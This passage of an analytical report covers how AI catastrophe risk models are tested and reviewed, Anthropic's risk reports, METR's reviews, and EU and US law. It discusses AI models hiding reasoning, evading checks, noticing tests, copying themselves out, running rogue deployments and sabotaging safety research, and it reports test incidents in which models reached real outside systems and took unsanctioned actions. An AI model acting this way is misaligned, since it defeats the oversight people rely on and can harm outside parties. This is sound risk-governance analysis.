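In a sensitivity analysis, the modeller changes the inputs and records how much the result moves. If the model only multiplies its inputs, raising any one of them by 10% raises the result by 10%, so the modeller has to vary each input across its own plausible range to see which matters most. In the invented example of 50 attempted attacks, the number of attempts might lie between 30 and 80, which changes the expected loss by a factor of 2.7. The success rate might lie between one in 5,000 and one in 200, a factor of 25, and the damage between $1 billion and $4 billion, a factor of 4. Research on the success rate would therefore be the most useful.

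Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the inputs keep the same ranking when different experts supply the values. A stable ranking shows that the risk model is coherent, but a coherent model can still be wrong. Varying the inputs also does not test the model's structure, as the section on banks explained.

A reverse stress test can cover the model's structure. Bank supervisors promoted this method after the 2008 crisis. They asked banks to assume they had failed and work out what could have caused it. For an AI risk estimate, the modeller starts from the limit and looks for assumptions that would push the estimate over it. Suppose the limit on expected loss in the same example is $1 billion a year, ten times the estimate. In the table, only one assumption changes at a time.

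| Assumption | Original value | Value that reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 50 | 500 |
| Success at the three steps | 20%, 10%, 5% | 43%, 22%, 11% |
| Share of attackers able to do the hardest step who can also do the other two | 2% | 20% |
| Cost of the worst attack in 100 | $2 billion | $1.8 trillion |

A tenfold rise in attempts within a year would be surprising, but the change in the third row would not, because people who can manage the hardest step of an attack are usually good at the easier ones. A modeller has to look for the 2%, since it comes from multiplying 20% by 10% and appears nowhere in the original calculation. Combined changes can be even more worrying. If the number of attempts doubles, raising the 2% to 10% is enough.

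The test shows how much room for error an estimate has. Righetti's figure for engineered epidemics has almost none, because it is close to the $100 billion threshold. The test doesn't show how likely any of the tested changes is, and it covers only the assumptions that someone thinks to vary.

### Precursors and uplift trials

Parts of a risk model may make predictions that analysts can check even if the catastrophe never happens. In the example, the model predicts that ten attackers a year complete the first step, one completes the first two, and one in 20 years completes all three. If 20 attackers complete the first step in a year, the prediction is probably wrong, because if it were right, at least 20 would do so only about once in 290 years. If ten complete the first step in a year and five of them also complete the second, the steps are probably not independent, because if they were,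 the chance of at least five doing so would be about 0.2%.

Nuclear regulators have long used such precursors. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. In 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a programme that calculates how likely each significant event at a plant was to end in core damage.

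AI risk modellers have no comparable record. Jackson and colleagues note that near misses are poorly documented. Precursors also provide little evidence about steps that nobody has yet reached.

Murray and colleagues propose comparing a risk model's predictions with total harm. If the model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures don't change, they would count that as strong evidence against it. This test is reasonable for frequent crimes such as phishing but works badly for rare attacks. In the example, a tenfold rise in the success rate, from one in 1,000 to one in 100, would still leave about 60% of years without a successful attack, so one year without one would be very little evidence against the model.

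Randomised trials can check some of the inputs. In an uplift trial, researchers give some participants access to an AI model and compare their results with those of a group without it. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the trial results with the risk model's estimates before adding those results to the risk model, because data already used to set an input can't provide an independent check of it.

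The trial has to be large enough to estimate the effect precisely. Suppose a risk model assumes that AI raises the share of novices who complete a step from 10% to 20%, and a trial with 100 people in each group finds exactly that. The 95% interval for the increase runs from about zero to 20 percentage points, so the result is compatible with almost no effect and with twice the assumed effect. With 400 people in each group, the interval narrows to between 5 and 15 points.

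Participants also differ from attackers. They may give up sooner, they don't risk prison, and when the subject is dangerous they work on harmless substitutes. Murray and colleagues add that uplift trials are expensive and that each trial covers only one AI model, so the results quickly go out of date. A trial of one step doesn't measure how the steps combine.

### Independent rebuilding

A more demanding check is to give a second team the same question and evidence and have it build its own risk model without seeing the first. The second team has to make every choice again, while a reviewer tends to accept the existing model's framework. A rebuild would probably have exposed the mistake in JPMorgan's spreadsheet, because another programmer was unlikely to divide by the same wrong number.

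Two teams that model the same risk separately can make the same mistake. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-warning program separately and ran a million tests on each version. At least two versions failed on the same test 1,255 times, far more often than if they had failed independently. Butler and Finelli point out that at very low failure rates, nobody can run enough tests to show that separate versions fail independently. Two risk modelling teams are likely to have even more in common than the programmers did, such as relying on the same few experts and incident reports. Both models may therefore be wrong even when their results agree, although at least one must be wrong if the results differ widely.

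### Ensembles of different models

Modellers can also keep several risk models permanently and compare their results. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe favoured such ensembles, and thought that agreement between models on priorities could matter more than agreement on totals. Two models' estimates of yearly damage might differ tenfold while the same safeguard ranks first in both.

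Agreement between risk models can be misleading, as research in finance shows. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014), in *Model Risk of Risk Models*, calculated daily value at risk with six common methods and divided the highest forecast by the lowest. A ratio of 1 means the methods agree perfectly.

| Period | Ratio for the S&P 500 |
|---|---|
| Average, 1974–2012 | 1.76 |
| Highest in the 2001 recession | 2.02 |
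| Highest in the 1998 crisis | 4.73 |
| Highest in the 1987 crash | 9.52 |
| Highest in the 2007–2009 recession | 6.74 |

The gaps were often larger for individual financial companies, and in the most extreme case the highest forecast was 71 times the lowest. *Marginals Versus Copulas* (2021), a later study of portfolio models, also found that disagreement about value at risk peaked on 29 October 2008, during the financial crisis.

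Danielsson and colleagues suggest that the methods diverge in crises because banks adopted them for performing well in calm markets, when a method that disagreed sharply with the rest might have been dropped. The methods treat past data and sudden shocks differently, but this matters little until conditions change. Ordinary backtesting can't settle which method is best in a crisis, because there are too few crises and the usual tests assume a stable process. AI risk models that give similar estimates for this year's AI systems could also diverge after a jump in capabilities, when decision-makers would need them most.

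Modellers must also choose how to combine the results of different models. Suppose three risk models put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. Their ordinary average is 0.37% and their geometric mean is 0.1%, so the risk would exceed a limit of 0.2% under the ordinary average but not under the geometric mean. If each model has a one-in-three chance of being right, the ordinary average is correct, by the same rule that Ord and colleagues apply to a possibly flawed argument. Weather forecasters can weight their models by past accuracy, but catastrophe modellers have no past accuracy to use, so they should publish the three results beside any average.

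### A test with falsified estimates

Researchers can also test the people who review a risk model. Murray and colleagues took a ransomware scenario with twelve probabilities and falsified three of them, including the reasons given for those three. They sent the scenario to one of their cybersecurity experts and warned that it might contain false values.

| Step of the attack | Original estimate | Falsified estimate | Reviewer's reaction |
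|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably "a little high"; suggested about 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | Also "a little high" |
| Collecting the victim's data | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle for the attacker |

The reviewer objected to all three estimates, and the researchers concluded that their process works as planned, at least for cyber risks. But the reviewer clearly rejected only the third. Without the warning, a reviewer who thought a number was a little high might well have accepted it.

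Even three clear successes would prove little. A reviewer who catches only 37% of false estimates would catch three out of three about 5% of the time. The researchers would need 29 successes in a row to show with about 95% confidence that a reviewer catches more than 90%. The published log also covers only the falsified estimates, so readers can't tell how often the reviewer objected to genuine ones. A reviewer who called every estimate a little high would also have passed the first two tests.

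The experiment illustrates why reviewers should look at each input. Two of the false values raised the attackers' chance of success and the third lowered it. Together they would have reduced the final probability by 39%, a small change for a model of this kind, so a reviewer who saw only the final probability might not have noticed them.

A better version would use several reviewers, give them no specific warning, include smaller errors and count false alarms. It could also help estimate how many genuine errors remain. If reviewers find 8 of 10 planted errors and 12 genuine ones, the model probably had about 15 genuine errors, so about three remain. This assumes that genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful when the error is an assumption that the reviewers share with the modellers.

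### A log of assumptions

These test results are useful only if someone can find them when conditions change. Jackson and colleagues therefore call for a system that records the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for them, and how confident the modellers are. Adding an owner and a trigger for review makes one person responsible for noticing when an assumption fails. The invented entry below records the assumption that the three steps in the example are independent.

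| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Success at one step doesn't make success at the others more likely |
| Where it enters | The multiplication 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 |
| Evidence | None directly; each percentage comes from a different set of incidents |
| Confidence | Low |
| Effect if wrong | Expected loss of up to $5 billion a year instead of $100 million |
| Point at which the limit is crossed | 20% of attackers who can do the hardest step can also do the other two |
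| Owner | The lead cyber analyst, who can withdraw the estimate |
| Trigger for review | Four or more attackers complete the second step within a year, or a new AI model helps with all three steps |
| Expiry date | 1 March 2027 |

The model predicts that one attacker a year will complete the second step. If that is right, four or more will do so by chance, setting off the trigger, in about one year out of 50. If instead half of those who complete the first step also complete the second, the trigger will go off in about three years out of four.

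A log can't contain an assumption that nobody has noticed, and a long log may make the few important entries hard to find. The modellers can start with the assumptions that could push the estimate over the limit, according to a reverse stress test, and add any on which a second team makes a different choice. The owner also needs access to the evidence. According to Jackson and colleagues, threat reports, incident databases and records of how attackers use AI models can help reveal a failed assumption. AI companies hold many of the usage records, so an owner outside the company may never learn that a trigger has occurred.

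## How AI companies' risk ratings are built and reviewed

AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own models, so outsiders usually learn of a risk rating only after the company has settled on it. Anthropic publishes long reports explaining its ratings, and METR has reviewed several of them. Readers can use these reports and reviews to trace a rating back to its assumptions.

Anthropic began with a pilot in October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered the risk that an AI model acts against its developers' intentions and so contributes to a later catastrophe. They made three general claims about Claude Opus 4: that it was unreliable at long, complex tasks, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

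The claim about unreliability soon became outdated, but the rating changed far less than Claude's capabilities did. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. By August 2026, Claude wrote a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

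| Date | Anthropic's rating of the risk from its models' own harmful actions |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Low |

In February 2026, the first edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) added three other threats. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and from novel ones "low", with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic concluded that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test". But it described the possible harm from sabotage only in relative terms, such as a 50% increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, and didn't give a starting likelihood. A 50% increase adds half a percentage point to a likelihood of 1% and five points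 to a likelihood of 10%.

### The August calculation

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks down the argument about misalignment much more formally. Anthropic calls a computation inside an AI model misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable, fully informed person would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, the principles Anthropic sets for the model. Honest mistakes don't count. The argument concerns how much catastrophic harm to expect from such computations in two models, Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, after safeguards have prevented what they can.

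With H for expected harm, the total has three parts:

H(total) = H(eight pathways) + H(other pathways) + H(engineered)

Engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or an AI model introduces deliberately, for example by poisoning training data. The other two terms cover misalignment that arises naturally. Anthropic lists eight pathways from such misalignment to catastrophe. An AI model could weaken safety research by holding back effort or by targeted interference. It could plant code or training data that helps future misaligned models. It could also copy itself out of the company, keep running inside it without permission, or undermine other AI developers or governments.

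Anthropic then divides the harm through these pathways by type of misalignment:

H(eight pathways) = H(known) + H(pervasive) + H(context-dependent)

Known misalignment is what Anthropic has reason to think exists. The other two terms refer to severe misalignment that nobody has found. If it is pervasive, it occurs across a broad range of inputs and should show up in training or testing. If it is context-dependent, it occurs in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. The expected harm from each type is a product:

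H(type) = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of harm not prevented

Anthropic gives these factors words instead of numbers.

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (claim 2) | Low (claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (claim 6) |
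| Unknown and context-dependent | Low together with the harm (claim 4) | See probability | Low (claim 5) |

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls the formulas accounting identities, which are true by definition but help only if someone can measure the terms. Splitting the risk into terms still helps critics see, for example, that Anthropic doesn't rate the harm from pervasive misalignment, so the argument there depends mainly on such misalignment being very unlikely.

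For the remaining terms of the total, Anthropic argues that its threat modelling is sufficient (claim 7) and that the risk from engineered misalignment is low (claim 8). Claim 7 is a version of the completeness assumption from the start of the report, supported mostly by the fact that Anthropic's staff thought hard about other routes and found none that mattered. Mowshowitz objects that ruling out eight listed dangers gives little reason to rule out unlisted ones, because the company designed its safeguards with the list in mind.

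### One premise behind several claims

Claim 1 is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. Much of the argument depends on this claim, although it doesn't appear in the formulas. If it is true, a lack of evidence of misbehaviour is good evidence that there is little of it.

| Claim | How it depends on claim 1 |
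|---|---|
| 2: known misalignment does little harm | The cases that staff have seen must be representative of those they haven't |
| 3: unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Tests and earlier use would have revealed it |
| 4: harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low | The same, with less confidence because rare behaviour is easier to miss |
| 5: safeguards will probably prevent most of the harm | A model that makes repeated attempts will be caught at least once |
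| 6: safeguards are somewhat likely to limit pervasive misalignment | Staff have to notice it before they can respond |
| 8: risk from engineered misalignment is low | Much less, since the argument is mainly that few people have the skill and the motive |

Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if claim 1 were false, which makes claim 1 a common cause in the sense used in the earlier section on independence. Anthropic also lists the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than expected among the report's limitations.

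In an invented example, three checks stand between a misaligned AI model and serious harm: tests before release, monitoring in use and the staff's response. Each fails 10% of the time, so if the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 cases. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the model has strong covert capabilities, in which case each check fails 90% of the time. For each check still to fail 10% of the time overall, it must fail about 5.8% of the time when the model lacks those capabilities. The chance that all three fail is then:

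0.05 × 0.9³ + 0.95 × 0.058³ ≈ 3.7%

This is about 37 times the figure for independent checks. If the chance of strong covert capabilities is only 1%, the same calculation gives 0.8%, which is still eight times the figure for independent checks. If the chance is 5%, more than 99% of the risk comes from the possibility that claim 1 is false, so better checks for open misbehaviour would hardly help. The 3.7% isn't the probability of a catastrophe, because a model that could hide misbehaviour may have no tendency to misbehave.

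The evidence for claim 1 comes largely from tests in which AI models struggled to reason without writing it down, to leave things out of their written reasoning and to disguise their actions. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise such tests. Research on what happens inside the models gives some independent reassurance.

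### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic attributed the higher rating in August to incidents in cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. On 4 August, AISI reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs. Anthropic had not reviewed those transcripts when it published its risk report ten days later. It published its analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October.

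Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low" and that it chose "low" because of the added uncertainty. Mowshowitz replies that claim 8 already rules out "very low", since Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low. The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so if "very low" meant one in 10,000 and "low" one in 1,000, the total would be at least one in 1,000. If the table had used numbers, anyone adding them up would have found the problem.

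Mowshowitz would have been inclined to rate the risk "medium". The same report therefore supports "very low", "low" or "medium", depending on the reader. Senior people inside Anthropic also disagreed about raising the rating, which the word "low" doesn't show. Reviewers can use these terms inconsistently too. In October 2025, METR agreed in one place that the risk from Opus 4 was "low" and in another that it was "very low".

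### The biological-weapons filter that wasn't running

Anthropic uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to block conversations that could help someone make a biological weapon. From May 2025, when it first released models with these filters, until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so there was no record to alert anyone.

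The February risk report came out during this gap. Anthropic now says the report didn't account for these platforms as a source of risk, and it has changed the rating from "very low" to "low". The original rating depended on a hidden assumption that the filter ran on all the traffic that mattered.

Coverage can matter more than the quality of a filter. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the dangerous requests it checks, but 1% of all dangerous requests bypass it. About 2% then get an answer, instead of 1%. Improving the filter to stop 99.9% lowers the share only to 1.1%, because almost all the remaining failures come from requests that bypass the filter, and a test of the filter would not reveal them.

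Afterwards, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people typed during the affected period. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which contractors try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have been put to either harmless or harmful use.

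The result is more reassuring about the 62 transcripts than about the red-teaming ones. Anthropic admits that before April 2026, someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer. Even if 30 of the 378 transcripts were clean, about 35 of the 378 could still have been misuse, at 95% confidence. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. But it thinks that finding the gap makes it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist.

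The cybersecurity incidents support that view. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the missed tests in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident among them. It occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose sabotage risk Anthropic rated "very low but not negligible" a month later. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

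### What METR's reviews disputed and changed

METR has repeatedly examined Anthropic's arguments before or after publication. Four of its reviews show what outside criticism can change.

| Review | What METR saw beyond the public version | Main dispute | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, pilot report | Unredacted report, draft internal review, sample test data, answers to questions | Whether Opus 4 could hide misaligned reasoning | Anthropic resolved many of the issues and published more detail |
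| March 2026, sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | Five passages missing from the public version | Whether awareness of tests weakened the evidence | Anthropic prepared a revised version |
| May 2026, February section on automated research | Additional internal material | Whether the evidence supported "very low" | Anthropic prepared a revised version |
| November 2026, August section on automated research | Private version and extensive internal data | How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work | Anthropic declared its threshold met |

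For the 2025 review, METR also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" confirming assumptions the argument depended on, though it couldn't publish the answers. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, compared with 9 and 3 in the final version. METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion. Its main disagreement was about the predecessor of claim 1. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, while METR thought that simple misaligned reasoning might never appear in the model's written thoughts. METR also suggested that Anthropic state which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would change the conclusion, as the log of assumptions described earlier does.

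In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. According to PulseAugur's summary, METR found the risk low but was concerned that the model's awareness of being tested could weaken the assessment and that some misaligned behaviour might have gone undetected.

The May review was more critical. Anthropic had rated the risk from automated research "very low" mainly because Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers. METR points out that this judgement depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all agreed, about one in six of their colleagues could still disagree. The respondents also worked for the company whose rating depended on their answers. METR found that the report did not adequately support its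 conclusion. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's draft changes, but recommended that readers start with the original review because it covered the report as first received.

In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its pace, although it was "less confident" in this assessment, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Such a doubling is Anthropic's early warning threshold, and in its November review METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic's policy counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its review, read the results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November,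 Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing the progress it expected from future models.

The August report also includes a review by an AI model. Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and had it check the draft for omissions and misleading statements. The review took 24 minutes. Mythos 5 found the misalignment section largely faithful, but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticised the complete redaction of an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without fully addressing them. Mythos 5 is also one of the two models that the section assesses, so it may be an unreliable reviewer if claim 1 is false, and its review can't provide independent evidence for that claim.

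### Other companies

The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about weaknesses in its own safeguards. This makes it hard to compare companies, because one that looks for gaps and reports them can appear more dangerous than one that does neither. METR has evaluated some of OpenAI's models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but a review of one model's release can miss failures elsewhere in the company, such as a filter that is turned off on a contractor platform.

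METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk of "rogue deployments" at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Rogue deployments are AI agents that run inside a company without its knowledge or permission. METR tested the companies' internal models and read the models' written reasoning. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR also wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve what non-public evidence METR would publish. METR states that the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

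METR found that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make it robust. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) notes that METR left out indirect ways in which AI could undermine human control. METR gave numbers for some test results, such as a catch rate above 80% for monitors in artificial scenarios, but put the main finding in words. "Plausibly" could describe a 5% chance or a 50% chance, which would call for very different responses.

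### Words or numbers

People who agree on a phrase to describe a risk may disagree about how likely it is. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's office for intelligence estimates, recalls that his analysts agreed in 1951 to call a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When he later asked what odds they'd had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

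Numbers also let people add up risks, compare them with a limit, and check estimates against outcomes where these exist. Anthropic's claim to pass a cost-benefit test is hard to assess without numbers.

However, nobody has data on how often AI models cause catastrophes, so a figure such as 0.03% would suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Readers may also repeat the figure without its conditions, as happened with the survey results discussed at the beginning. A company that has to stay below a numerical limit has a reason to choose favourable inputs, as banks did. Anthropic says its staff have no consensus on how likely automated research is to cause serious harm, and a single number would hide that disagreement.

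But the word "low" doesn't show it either, and a range would. The objections are strongest against publishing only a total. If Anthropic published its probability that claim 1 is false, and the failure rate it would then expect from each safeguard, critics could repeat the calculation above with the company's own figures and dispute each one.

A verbal scale whose terms have defined probability ranges is a possible compromise. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "exceptionally unlikely" for probabilities below 1%. A scale for AI catastrophes would need finer steps below 1%, since yearly risks of 0.9% and 0.001% call for different decisions.

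### How independent the reviewers are

METR's rights have varied between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the August report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But readers never learn about the reviews a company blocks, so the published ones may be more favourable than the full set.

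Anthropic announced better terms in *An update on independent evaluators* in October 2026. Six METR employees now have access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff, and the company compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

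The November assessment of acceleration shows how much redaction still matters. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, as well as forecasts for a future one. Anthropic said the redactions mentioned earlier were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that its findings depended on redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know which evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

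OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. An assumption can go unexamined if neither side thinks to include it in the scope, as one about the contractor platforms did in Anthropic's February report.

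Funding may also put pressure on evaluators. METR relies on donations and says it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some have given it free access to models and computing credits. Goodfire is a company that Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, invested in in 2025. Even an evaluator that takes no money from AI companies needs their cooperation for its next review, which gives it a reason to avoid conflict.

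In the bank supervisors' terms, METR has the expertise for effective challenge and considerable independence. Its influence comes from what it publishes, because it can't make a company change a rating or delay a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can request an outside review of a risk report but did not request one for the August report.

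METR also reviews both companies, so a mistake in its methods could affect what the public believes about each. OpenAI's use of four assessors reduces this reliance on METR only where two or more of them examine the same claim.

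## What the law requires and how regulators could audit risk models

An evaluator who examines a company's risk model by agreement depends on the company's goodwill. A law could instead give someone the right to examine the model and the power to act on its faults. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted rules for frontier models, the most advanced AI models. Jackson and colleagues observe that the EU and Californian rules call for risk assessments but do not specify most of the method.

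### The EU Code of Practice

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. A company can show compliance by following the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way.

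The Code treats modelling and estimation as separate tasks. Under Measure 3.3, a signatory models how each systemic risk could lead to harm, using methods that are at least "state of the art". Under Measure 3.4, it estimates the probability and severity of that harm. It may give the result as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format. The result may be verbal, such as "moderate", or numerical, such as a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. A verbal rating like Anthropic's therefore meets the format requirement, as does a simulation.

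The Code's glossary describes the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't specify which methods qualify and that experts don't agree on any. So an inspector who objects to an assumption of independence has no listed method to hold the company to. However, an open standard can become more demanding as research advances. A fixed list from July 2025 would have left out SaferAI's method, which came out five months later.

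A signatory has to include some of its assumptions in the report it sends to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, and the public gets at most a summary of that report. The company explains how it assumes people will use the model, why the risk is acceptable, and what safety margin it has allowed. It also states the conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, which are similar to the review triggers discussed earlier. But the Code doesn't expressly require the company to report the assumptions inside the calculation, such as the shape of a distribution's tail.

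Signatories must make someone responsible for internal assurance and, with some exceptions, have outside evaluators test the AI model. An outside evaluator could test the AI model well without ever seeing the risk model. The AI Office can demand documents and appoint independent experts to evaluate an AI model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

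### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, the framework describes the company's governance, its alignment with recognised standards, and its procedures for identifying, assessing and mitigating major risks. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and say how far it used outside evaluators.

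SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. It doesn't set a probability at which the risk becomes unacceptable, so each company chooses its own thresholds. It also doesn't require companies to list their assumptions or hand over the calculation behind a summary. A California State Assembly (2025) analysis of an earlier version noted that the bill set no particular standards for companies' plans. Independent audits were to start in 2030, but legislators dropped them to address opponents' concerns, according to a later Assembly analysis.

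The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that wrongly but reasonably believed its filter covered all traffic would probably have a defence. This makes sense as a rule about honesty, but it means the law does little about assumptions the company hasn't noticed.

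SB 53 may help risk modellers most through its incident reports, which developers must file within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent. Over several years, these reports could supply some of the precursor data that AI risk models lack.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It also creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The department has long examined other organizations' models, but the act doesn't require developers to disclose the assumptions in their risk models.

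Illinois, like California and New York, has enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state bills that passed were modest and mirrored what the industry already did. It also notes that the US government wants a federal framework that would override state laws, so any of these duties could change.

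### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

An auditor can check whether an estimate is below a limit only if someone has set one, and a company that sets its own limit can also change it.

SB 53 deliberately leaves this choice to companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains why. Policymakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies verify what they say. The report recommends strengthening the state's capacity for evaluation and assessment, ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates its own development. California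 has yet to settle how detailed the companies' frameworks must be, and that will largely determine whether outsiders see any of the assumptions.

The same month, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reached a different view: decisions about acceptable risk must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. The UK has no law on frontier AI safety. The first of ten gaps the committee lists is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds, and another is the lack of independent verification of safety claims. AISI tests AI models before release, but only because companies cooperate, and nobody has to act if its assessment differs from the company's. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the committee's chair that the day should be the start of "a new conversation about AI" (Byrne,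 *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

The committee has the better argument on who should set the limit, because most of the people a catastrophe would harm are not the company's customers or shareholders. But a government that wants a numerical limit must also specify what the limit applies to. Suppose it allows a yearly risk of one in 10,000 for each AI model. If five companies each run ten such models and the risks add up, the country accepts a total risk of about 0.5% a year, which no company can see in its own risk report.

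### Supervisors who examine the company's own model

In the design closest to bank regulation, the company builds the risk model and a public supervisor examines it. The supervisor can demand the calculation, question the people who wrote it and order changes. Its income doesn't depend on repeat business from the company, and it can compare several companies' assumptions about the same threat.

Its main weakness is a shortage of examiners who understand both AI and risk modelling, and companies can pay such people far more than regulators can. The later jobs of people who worked on the Carnegie report illustrate how small the field is. One author has moved to Anthropic, an adviser has moved to OpenAI, and another author has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports under SB 53. Even well-staffed supervisors can examine the wrong things, as the OCC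 did before JPMorgan's losses.

### Auditors whom the company doesn't choose

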